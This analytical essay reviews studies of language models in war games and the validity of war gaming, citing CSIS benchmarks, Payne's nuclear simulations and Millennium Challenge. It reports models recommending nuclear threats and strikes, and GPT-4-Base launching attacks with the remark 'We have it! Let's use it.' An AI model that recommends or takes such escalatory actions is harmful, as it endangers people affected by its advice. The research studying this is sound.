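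Wolfe wants future versions to include Putin's tolerance for risk and the events that might provoke him. This would probably make the AI more interesting to play against, but it would also build a theory of Putin into the game. If the designers write that humiliation makes him reckless, the AI will act recklessly after a humiliation, and the players will learn what the designers believe. The organisers could instead write several profiles based on competing theories and see which NATO responses work reasonably well against all of them.

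Expert ratings show only whether an AI behaves as experts expect, and experts can be wrong about Russia too. Testing the AI's predictions would be a better check. Before a large NATO exercise, the organisers could ask the AI and several specialists how Moscow will respond, then compare their accuracy with that of a simple forecast that Moscow will do the same as last time. CSIS could test Red Kraken in the same way on the next Chinese hacking campaigns that come to light. The test has to use future events, because a language model may have been trained on accounts of how past crises ended. Accurate predictions in peacetime wouldn't guarantee accurate predictions in a war, but an AI that couldn't beat the simple forecast would be a poor guide in peace or war.

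## Games played only by language models

When language models take every seat, organisers don't have to recruit players and can repeat a crisis hundreds of times while changing a single sentence of the briefing. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, expect model players to complete hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months for a few dozen. They value the control as much as the speed, because organisers can write a model player's background into its prompt, whereas human players bring opinions formed over their careers and may be tired.

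Jensen, Atalan and Tadross, writing for CSIS, make the more practical argument that a think tank that struggles to get an American general for one day has little hope of recruiting someone close to the Chinese government. They want to train models to represent the people a think tank can't recruit, as CSIS later did with Red Kraken. Every student at a military school could then plan with a simulated ally and fight a simulated enemy. The money now spent on travel, fees and "grumpy consultants playing the enemy" would go to collecting training data.

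League and Dawson call for replication standards that go beyond a record of prompts. A designer should also explain how each decision followed from the one before, and show where that logic breaks down when the data or the players change. Models make replication easier in one respect, because another team can rerun the same prompt. But companies update and withdraw their models, so League and Dawson recommend keeping a local copy.

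The evidence that models can replace people is weaker. Jensen, Atalan and Tadross point to studies in which artificial data matched the response patterns of various groups of people, but answering questions as a typical voter would is very different from commanding a fleet. Running a game more times doesn't make a model's decisions more like people's. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Suppose experienced officers would fire first in 15 percent of crises and a model would do so in 30 percent. A thousand runs would put the model's rate between about 27 and 33 percent, a precise estimate that is still about twice the officers' rate.

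### Multiple-choice foreign policy

CSIS and Scale AI began with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 scenarios written by experts, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario described a decision facing an unnamed "Actor A", with two or three possible answers. Putting different countries in the roles produced 66,473 questions. The researchers tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro-002, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

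The researchers scored escalation using categories from a standard dataset of disputes between states. An attack, a blockade, a clash or a declaration of war counted as the most escalatory answer. Some questions also had a middle option, such as a show of force. Cyber operations went in the middle too, so a model that tends to choose hacking looks more moderate than it would if hacking counted as an attack.

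The models differed a great deal. On questions with two options, Llama 3.1 8B chose force about 45 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 17 percent, according to CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. The models also often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more willing to recommend escalation to France and Britain than to the other countries CSIS plotted.

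Jensen and colleagues call these differences biases, although they say the questions have no correct answers. The number of questions makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each scenario is used for about 166 questions on average, which differ mainly in the names of the countries, so the findings on escalation rest on 100 situations. The researchers kept most of the questions private because future models might learn them during training. This is a good reason, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test, something Jensen and Atalan had asked other designers to allow.

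All seven models are now old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and several Chinese models, though these are no longer the latest either. Its 151 scenarios cover nuclear crises, arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping others from building them. The researchers changed the countries and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers. This time the researchers released the scenarios, prompts and answers.

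In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in between 8 and 22 percent of their answers depending on the model. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

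The pattern across countries differs from the one in 2025. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. The earlier benchmark measured the use of force in general, so the models haven't necessarily reversed their advice, but the 2025 result isn't a fixed feature of language models. Jensen and colleagues also use the word "bias" more carefully this time, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

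The models often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such prompts produced 78 percent of the nuclear answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model. An official who asked DeepSeek only once might receive a recommendation to threaten nuclear war that it would not have repeated if asked again.

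The researchers count scenarios rather than answers when they test for significance, which avoids the main statistical mistake in CSIS's ranking of staff designs. The benchmark has no human answers to the same questions, so nobody can tell whether threatening nuclear war in 22 percent of these crises is unusually aggressive.

### Eight nations and 21 teams

Unlike a benchmark, which tests one decision at a time, a simulation lets each decision change the situation that the other players face. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model summarised the consequences. The researchers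 tried five models and three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination.

Each action received a score for its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. One act of posturing therefore cancels out two acts of de-escalation. All five models escalated at first, and none had de-escalated significantly by the end. But GPT-4 averaged about 10 in the neutral scenario without using violence. A nation could reach the same score with two or three acts of posturing a day.

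In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 chose nuclear use in only 0.2 percent of its actions, but eight nations take hundreds of actions in two weeks, so it averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, launched about 20 per simulation and once wrote as its reason, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any scenario.

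Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with their models. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 107 national security experts for *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in 21 teams. The teams played advisers to the US president while an American carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, they set the rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they planned a response after learning that the weapon had killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each simulated 80 teams of six with the same briefing and the same 21 possible actions.

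GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 13 of the 21 actions. For GPT-4, this was true of 8 actions. With 21 human teams, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 34 percentage points or more for an action that half of the teams chose. The significant differences were serious. For example, GPT-3.5 chose to let the AI weapon fire by itself more often than the experts did.

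The simulated players also didn't behave like members of a team. They made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when told to argue, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Teams of pacifists made much the same choices as teams of aggressive sociopaths. This is a problem for the plan to fill empty seats with models, because an organiser needs a simulated Chinese general to decide differently from a simulated American diplomat. Newer models may be better at this, but a designer who relies on them should test it first.

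### Nuclear use in 20 games out of 21

The most alarming results came from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February 2026, which tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led opposing nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and announced their own. They then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions were eight kinds of concession, a return to the starting positions, 11 steps short of nuclear weapons and ten nuclear steps, from a verbal warning to the destruction of cities.

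In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side crossed the threshold for what Payne calls tactical nuclear use. No model ever chose a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, though in two of these GPT-5.2 had picked a lower step and the simulation's random accidents raised it to all-out war.

Payne's 95 percent figure includes every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of those options are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. Including them probably changes the figure little, because Payne reports only three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

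The length of the games matters more. They lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 9 percent chance of crossing the threshold, 95 percent of games would include at least one crossing. Even a 2 percent chance would produce one in almost half of the games. Decisions in a real crisis aren't independent, since one strike makes another more likely, but the calculation shows that a model that nearly always recommends restraint can still be dangerous if it is consulted often enough. Payne's result therefore doesn't contradict the low rates in the nuclear benchmark.

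Payne's rules also penalised restraint. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded while its rival pressed on would therefore lose territory, which largely explains why no model conceded. One state was always the designated aggressor. The scenarios added further pressure to escalate. In one, according to the briefing, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

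GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. In some of the deadline games, whoever held more territory at the end would win everything, so a losing side had no reason to wait. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines can't be fully isolated.

Payne's best reply to the criticism that the rules caused the escalation is that different models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings, while Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns. The models also saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers the game used to rank them, although they saw the result of every turn and could learn from it.

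Some of the "personalities" Payne describes are harder to separate from the briefing. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", partly because of remarks such as that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. But several of these remarks come from games in which Gemini played the leader of State Beta, whom the briefing describes as unpredictable and dramatic. The briefing therefore supplied some of Gemini's language, but it doesn't explain everything, because Payne found that each model's general pattern of behavior persisted whichever state it led.

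### Ways out, until the goal changed

League and Dawson expected to see the same escalation when they ran their own simulation. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, were in a military crisis over a long-standing border dispute. The model players set their own goals and wrote their moves in their own words. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

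League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the peaceful results may be partly luck. If they played the first two versions three times each, and the true rate of nuclear use was one game in four, there would still be an 18 percent chance that all six games ended without it. They acknowledge this, and also point out that their simulation differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the goals and the menu, and that they don't know which one mattered. Payne's territorial reward for escalation may also have mattered.

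### Why do models escalate?

One explanation for why the models escalate is the text they are trained on. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate, and that models learn this imbalance. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) develops the argument, noting that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while officials mostly express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text therefore learns from many examples of leaders who seem ready to launch. Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more about restraint and how to accept defeat, partly so that future models will be trained on it.

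GPT-4-Base, by far the most violent of Rivera's models, fits this explanation because it had learned from a great deal of text but lacked the later training in safe behaviour. Payne similarly suspects that training with human feedback explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines. (Panda and Reddie present Payne as blaming this training for escalation, which is nearly the reverse of Payne's argument.) But training text can't be the whole explanation, because League and Dawson's players had presumably read the same strategists and still found ways out of the first two crises.

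Models may also escalate because the game gives them a goal that is easier to reach by force. League and Dawson's third version supports this explanation, and so does an overlooked result from the experiment with human experts. Lamparth and colleagues ran their simulation with and without the president's three priorities, which were first to protect American lives, then to limit damage to the carrier group and, last, to avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, and GPT-4 was less likely to order the fleet to hold fire.

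*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers broader evidence that a game's structure matters. In 320 games, four models went to war 65 percent of the time under the basic rules. This fell to 42.5 percent when they could communicate and rose to 100 percent when they were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Game theorists would expect a known ending to be dangerous, because a player can attack in the last round without fearing revenge, so its rival has a reason to attack one round earlier, and so on back to the start. Payne's deadlines may have had a similar effect. The choice of model also mattered, with GPT-5 going to war in 96 percent of its games and the other three averaging about 64 percent.

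The third explanation is that the models had to choose from a fixed list of options. A list that includes a nuclear strike reminds the model that the option exists, and it may leave out a compromise that the model would have proposed. In a small check of this, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions from the nuclear benchmark and asked the models to write in what they would recommend instead. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers about crises and 14 of 24 about arms control, and all 14 of the arms control alternatives proposed cooperation with conditions. Most of the 40 alternatives across all subjects resembled an option already on the list, and only one had a nuclear element. The fixed list therefore distorted the arms control answers considerably but probably affected the crisis answers less. It could matter more in a long game, where one missing compromise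 can affect later moves.

*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) reports 60 runs of a simulated Cuban missile crisis, in which 93 percent of the paths ended in de-escalation. This is weak evidence that models can be peaceful even in a structured game, because the language model only proposed the possible moves, and an algorithm chose between them by working backwards from the outcomes. The model had also almost certainly read how the real crisis ended, and may have been repeating it. League and Dawson noticed models repeating history in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened beforehand.

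### A partial test with prompts and temperature

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested how easily a user could reduce escalation. They repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and kept the menu of 27 actions. They varied the prompt and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Each version ran ten times:

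| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Model first considers risks and rewards | 4.61 | −28% |
| Model first considers ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent, while an instruction of a sentence or two to think about avoiding escalation more than halved it. This counts against the strongest version of the training-text explanation, because the model's training text was the same in both cases. The comparison doesn't test the effect of the fixed menu, which didn't change. The nations also kept their assigned goals, which Rivera and colleagues acknowledge can conflict.

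Lowering a model's temperature makes its most likely choice more likely and its rare choices rarer. In a simplified case, suppose that a model has a 1 percent chance of choosing "launch" and a 99 percent chance of choosing "negotiate" at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so 1 to 99 becomes 1 to 9,801 and the chance of a launch falls to about 0.01 percent. But if the model starts with a 60 percent chance of choosing "launch", the same change raises that chance to about 69 percent. The nuclear benchmark used a temperature of 1, so a lower setting would probably have made the answers more consistent without improving the advice.

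Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careful users can reduce escalation in one small model, although even with the de-escalation prompt, the average escalation score had climbed to 6.5 by the last day. The results don't show that the advice was good, because the score doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, and a nation that gave its rivals everything they wanted could score extremely well.

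### A design that would separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose to settle the question with a few hundred games, all using one fixed version of one model in one scenario. The game would have four versions, since players would either be assigned goals or set their own, and would either choose from a menu or write free text.

With 100 games of each version, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of goals or menus that changed the share of games with nuclear use by about 14 percentage points. Goals might also matter more when there is a menu, but the experiment could reliably detect this only if the effect of goals differed by about 28 points between games with a menu and games without one. As with staff plans, the judges who classify the free-text moves should not know which goals the players had.

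Because every game would use the same model, this design can't test the influence of training text. For that, researchers could take a model that they can download and modify, train one copy further on accounts of restraint and negotiated endings, and train another on the same amount of unrelated text. They should also vary the rule that rewards escalation with territory. Each explanation then makes its own prediction:

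| Explanation | What the researchers change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | One copy reads more about restraint | That copy escalates less under identical rules |
| Assigned goals | Players set their own goals | Escalation falls with or without a menu |
| Fixed menu | Players write their own moves | Escalation falls whoever sets the goals |
| Scoring rule | Escalation no longer wins territory | Escalation falls, especially near a deadline |

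More than one prediction could come true. Existing evidence suggests that both the model and the game matter, so the useful result would be the size of each effect.

### When a model can stand in for a person

Panda and Reddie argue that games among language models produce data about language models, and that treating them as evidence about human leaders is a category error. League and Dawson agree that such games are better evidence about the models than about how people would fight. They still consider the models worth studying, because they expect teams of people and AI to make future decisions. A defence ministry about to buy an AI adviser does need to know how the model behaves, but it should test the product with the instructions, documents and settings its staff will use, since a different prompt can change the results as much as a different model.

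Using models to learn about people requires evidence that the two behave alike. Lamparth and colleagues compare them directly, as does *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which gives people and several models the same menu of actions in a simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Even if models choose each action as often as people, an organiser who wants to study the effect of a new weapon also needs them to respond to the weapon as people do.

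Lamparth and colleagues changed three parts of their scenario to see whether the choices of the experts and the models would change. Making China more aggressive affected the experts and both models. The training of the crew that operated the AI weapon affected neither the experts nor the models. The weapon's accuracy affected both models but had no clear effect on the experts, though their choices leaned towards one. This difference may only reflect the sample sizes, because each model played 80 games and there were just 21 human teams.

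The nuclear hacking experiment with 115 human teams would be a tougher test. Researchers could give models the same briefings and see whether nuclear attacks again came only from teams that could disable the rival's weapons. They could do the same with CSIS's experiment on a rival's AI, though its result is much less certain because it had only 29 players. Models' training data may already include accounts of both studies, so the fairest comparison would use a new human game whose results stayed secret until the models had played.

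If the models matched people in that game, organisers could reasonably use them to explore small variations, such as a different number of missiles or a later deadline. The match would be weaker evidence of how people would act in scenarios further from the one they had played. It would be weakest for a nuclear war, because no leader has ever had to decide how to fight one against another nuclear power.

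## From a game's result to a strategy

Language models may not behave like people, and people may not behave in a war game as they would in a war. *External validity* is the degree to which a game's result holds outside the game. Anyone who uses a game to justify a plan, a purchase or a law depends on its external validity.

Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy an AI system for air defence because, in a war game, the teams that had it kept their airfield open and went on the offensive. The game supports the purchase only if four conditions hold. The players must make roughly the decisions that real commanders would. The rules must match how the system and the enemy's missiles perform in reality. The result must be similar when other people play, and the report must include any games in which the system did badly. An official who is 80 percent sure of each condition, and treats them as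 independent, can be only 41 percent sure that all four hold.

Some lessons can be drawn from a single game. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, describes a game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster rather than expect it to arrive. One game was enough because anyone could confirm the rule by looking it up.

### Where the chain breaks

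The people who play a game may not be the ones the organisers wanted. ARI, a Washington group that works on AI policy, opens *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* with an imagined Pentagon game. Four-star generals and undersecretaries are invited, but they are busy with meetings, so substitutes play instead. Even the intended players tend to be bolder than they would be in a war. Rubel gives several reasons: nobody dies, no subordinate protests at a dangerous order, and players don't need to save anything for after the game ends. In Cold War games, American players often lost their amphibious ships because they had left them exposed.

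A comparison between two groups can still be valid despite this problem if both are too bold by the same amount. It is less likely to be valid if one group has a new weapon that gives bold players more ways to act boldly. No one knows how far the boldness extends. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, points out that it is a leap to assume that players think as leaders would under the stress of real decisions when a game's stakes represent destroyed cities and millions of deaths.

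Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack that CSIS helped run in June 2001, had a doubtful rule. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, criticise its assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 125 if each person infects five. The former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, told Congress afterwards that the members of the simulated National Security Council had been desperate. Their desperation was probably genuine, but they were reacting to an epidemic that the designers had made almost unstoppable.

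A less visible fault spoiled the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, which was about fast decisions, the benefit many people now expect from AI. American commanders with networked computers had to act quickly to avoid terrible losses. They struck first and won, and the official verdict praised the speed the network had given them. Rubel, who observed the game, rejects this verdict. The game's directors had pressed the small group of experts playing the political leaders to decide quickly and aggressively. A real president might have taken days to approve a first strike, however fast the network was.

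Luck is easier to deal with, provided the organisers can replay the game. In one teaching game at the college, a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet after five consecutive rolls of 1 or 2 on a ten-sided die, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. A Blue player complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Playing the game a hundred times would have shown how unusual the result was.

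Adding up results from different games doesn't help in the same way. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of the same class are sunk. In one, the umpires work out the losses carefully because the game is about that kind of ship. In the other, they sink the ships deliberately to see how commanders handle the reports. Only the first game provides evidence that the ships are vulnerable, but a tally would count both. He also describes a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more often it came up. The same senior experts attended game after game, so findings recurred partly because the same people repeated them.

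The last link fails when somebody leaves out an awkward result. Rubel calls such results "whispers". Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese naval officers rehearsed their attack in a war game. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during their raid on the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question because it threatened a plan that relied on surprise, and they had no time to write another. They didn't order more searches in the direction the Americans later came from.

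Selective publication can do similar damage even if no one falsifies a result. Suppose a new AI system gives no advantage, so each game is equally likely to make it look good or bad. A sponsor who pays for six games has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one good result. If the sponsor publishes only the favourable games, readers will see three good results on average and no bad ones.

### Experience, indications or experiments

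War gamers disagree about what a game produces. Perla and McGrady think its main product is a change in the player. A reader briefly believes a novel and then discounts it, partly because the reader can't act on its events. A player has to act on the story and defend each choice to the others in the room, and so has less chance to start disbelieving it again. Perla and McGrady call the result "synthetic experience", and they expect it to help players even in a crisis quite unlike the one in the game.

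The scientific support for this mechanism is thin. Perla and McGrady cite an experiment that they concede "doesn't prove much". Students read either a plain or a suspenseful account of how George Washington became the first US president, and those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he had. Perla and McGrady's best historical example is the US Navy's games between the world wars, which helped train the commanders who later won in the Pacific. But they also mention a game that the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004, which didn't seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year.

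An article in War on the Rocks said that five years after the Pentagon began reviving war games, nobody knew whether they were working. A reply to similar criticism, also in War on the Rocks, cited research showing that people learn from experience, and warned against making games so rigorous that they become worse experiences. This dispute is easier to settle than most in the field. A military school could randomly assign half of a class to play a game while the other half studied the same material for the same number of hours. Both halves would then face a different crisis, and judges who didn't know who had played would grade their decisions.

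Even a positive result wouldn't make games good evidence for a purchase. A vivid story can change people whether or not it is accurate, as Dark Winter showed. Perla and McGrady write that a novel about biological terrorism alarmed President Clinton so much in the 1990s that he asked intelligence experts to assess it. After the novel and a White House war game, he asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The money may have been well spent, but a gripping novel is not evidence about the size of the threat. Clinton was right to ask the experts, and officials could also ask experts to assess a gripping war game.

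Rubel is more interested in what people outside the room can learn. He thinks games produce "indicative" knowledge, meaning they point to possibilities and potential links between causes and effects. He borrows the reasoning from John Hanley, who ranked problems by how much about them is unknown. An engineer designing a bridge knows nearly everything that matters, and a navy searching for a submarine knows at least the odds. In a contest with an opponent, the outcome also depends on the other side's free choices, and in the least structured problems people can't even list what they need to know. War belongs mostly in the last group. A loosely structured method can explore it, but the answers will be imprecise.

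He therefore suggests treating the record of a game as artificial military history. The analyst establishes what happened, traces it back to decisions and rulings, and then judges the decisions. The final outcome deserves some weight if the adjudication strictly followed good rules. If umpires steered the game, they may have started from the situation the sponsor wanted and worked backwards to the losses that would produce it. Such a game can expose a flaw in a plan, but it can't show who would win.

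Political scientists have tried to get firmer knowledge out of games. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, stress *ecological validity*, the extent to which people behave in a test as they do in real life. As Tecott summarises their case, games absorb people more than surveys do, and researchers can recruit players who resemble real decision-makers, let them interact, and confront them with the consequences of their choices. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend using games to explain events rather than predict them. Tecott finds this too modest, arguing that if a well-designed game, played many times, shows that one thing tends to cause another, it should also improve people's predictions. She also insists that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough.

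In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) argue that analytical games should become proper experiments. They say that to find out whether decision-support algorithms make nuclear command more dangerous, organisers need to run games with and without the algorithms, use random assignment, and provide enough detail for another team to repeat the work. They think a game played once shows one possible future and gives no reason to believe it is the most likely one.

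### What 425 games could settle

Their own experiment shows both the strengths of this approach and the realism lost by using it. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) tested whether nuclear weapons with limited effects, such as a low explosive yield, make nuclear use more likely. They built SIGNAL, an online game in which three invented countries compete for resources and territory over five rounds. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only high-yield ones, and in 216 they also had the limited kind. The players came from a Berkeley laboratory, an online marketplace for paid tasks and a convenience sample.

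According to the published regression, players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of games under both conditions. Adding the limited weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2 percent, which was far from statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of a third in the odds to a rise of 57 percent, so even with 425 games, the effect could be substantial in either direction.

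A survey by the same researchers, with similar scenarios, did find a significant increase. Goldblum and Reddie later wrote that SIGNAL had given "some support" to the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely, which is generous to the theory. They argue that games are better than surveys because players are more absorbed and face consequences. If they are right, the game's result should count for more than the survey's when the two disagree.

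The 73 percent rate of nuclear use is a bigger obstacle to using SIGNAL as a guide to real crises. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite many crises. Players knew the game would end after five rounds, and some may have attacked in the last round because nobody could retaliate afterwards. Leaving out that round lowers the share of games with nuclear use to about 61 percent in the group with only high-yield weapons, which is still very high. The difference between the two groups might carry over to real crises even though the overall rate clearly doesn't, but the game can't test that assumption.

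Reddie and Goldblum found little difference between games with more and fewer players who had expert backgrounds, with one exception. Each additional player with national security experience was associated with about 40 percent higher odds that somebody would use a high-yield weapon. This could be chance, since they estimated many such relationships, but it is still a reason not to assume that online volunteers can stand in for officials. Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues had already objected to experimental games on this ground in *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (2019).

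*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a "trilemma" in which designers must trade off analytical usefulness, realism and engaging play. A simple game produces clean data but may bore its players or leave out something that would have changed their minds. A detailed game may prompt associations the designer didn't intend. In SIGNAL, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though neither was labeled that way.

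The schools therefore disagree partly because their purposes differ, but some of the disagreement is real. Perla and McGrady say that nobody can replicate an absorbing role-playing game the way a computer repeats a simulation. Rubel thinks data from most games are unsuited to statistics, except for simple command-and-control games that organisers run many times. Goldblum and Reddie reply that without repetition and a control group, analysts cannot tell whether the new technology caused the result. They are right, so a sponsor who wants to say that AI *caused* teams to do better needs both, while one looking for flaws in a plan can follow Rubel and run a single game.

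### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous dispute over a war game concerns Millennium Challenge, which tried to serve several purposes at once. US Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002 as a three-week combination of field exercise and computer war game, with about 13,500 participants and a cost of about $250 million. The command wanted to try out new ideas for fast, networked warfare, including "effects-based operations", which Rubel describes as planning around the indirect consequences of military action.

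Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the red side, a country in the Persian Gulf. When Blue delivered an ultimatum, he decided to attack first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue couldn't intercept them, then struck the approaching fleet with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded the loss of 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

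The organisers restored the fleet and continued the game. As play went on, they also restricted Red, telling it to switch on air-defence radars, which made them easy to destroy, and not to fire on certain aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper found that his staff were receiving instructions that contradicted his own, and he stepped down as commander during the exercise. He objected that the command would now claim to have validated ideas it had never tested against an opponent free to choose its own moves.

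The organisers had serious reasons to restore the fleet. Thousands of real troops were waiting to carry out scheduled landings and parachute drops. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that stopping on the first day would have prevented nearly two weeks of further experiments. Supporters of the decision also said that the simulation had placed the fleet unrealistically close to shore and hadn't represented its defences properly.

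Japanese umpires did something similar in the rehearsal for Midway, when they brought back a carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel thinks they were justified, though historians often cite the decision as proof of arrogance. The hit came from an improbable dice roll, and removing the carrier would have let chance determine the rest of the game. By the same reasoning, restoring Blue's fleet in 2002 was acceptable if the organisers also recorded the attack as a result and investigated it.

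The later restrictions are much harder to defend. Joint Forces Command agreed with Van Riper on this point, acknowledging in its own report on the exercise that the restrictions had eventually scripted the outcome and ensured a Blue victory. Blue's victory is therefore not evidence that the new concepts worked, although the exercise may still have shown whether the staffs could use the new equipment and procedures.

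Van Riper's success shows how an opponent could avoid electronic surveillance and attack first, which was worth testing separately. It doesn't show that a real carrier group would have sunk, because it happened once, in a simulation whose treatment of the fleet is disputed. The organisers could have replayed the opening ten times on computers, with the fleet further out and its defences working, while the troops continued their landings. If Red had still sunk the carrier in half the runs, the objection about the simulation would have been much weaker.

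### Force Design 2030

Outsiders know roughly what happened in Millennium Challenge and argue about what it means, but they can't see most of the evidence in the dispute over Force Design 2030. General David Berger, the Marine Corps commandant, published that plan in March 2020. Under it, the Marines would give up all their tanks, cut their cannon artillery from 21 batteries to 5, and shrink by about 12,000 people over ten years. The savings would pay for missiles, drones and units that could fight from small bases within reach of Chinese weapons. Berger cited war games as one of the reasons for the changes.

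By 2022 a group of retired generals, prominently including Van Riper, was campaigning against the plan. They argued that the Marines were giving up the mix of tanks, artillery and aircraft that had made them useful anywhere in the world, in order to prepare for one kind of war against one opponent. They also asked to see the war games. Because the results were classified, outsiders had to trust the officers whose plan the games supported. Some critics suspected that the organisers had designed the games to produce the answer their leaders wanted.

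Supporters of the plan replied that the games dealt with war plans and the weaknesses of American weapons, which the Marine Corps couldn't show to China. They added that the games were one of several sources, along with studies and field experiments. Berger's plan listed questions that needed more games and analysis, and the service has since changed parts of it. The supporters have a fair point about secrecy, but it applies to only some of the information the critics requested. The Marine Corps could publish when each game took place, what question it addressed, who played Red and what counted against the plan, without revealing secrets such as a missile's range.

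The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory reports 31 games since 2019 in support of the redesign, but that total covers years after the March 2020 decision. Later games may have improved the plan, but they can't have justified adopting it. To judge whether the games supported the decision, an outsider would need to know how many came before it, and how many of those compared the new force with the old one in the same scenario.

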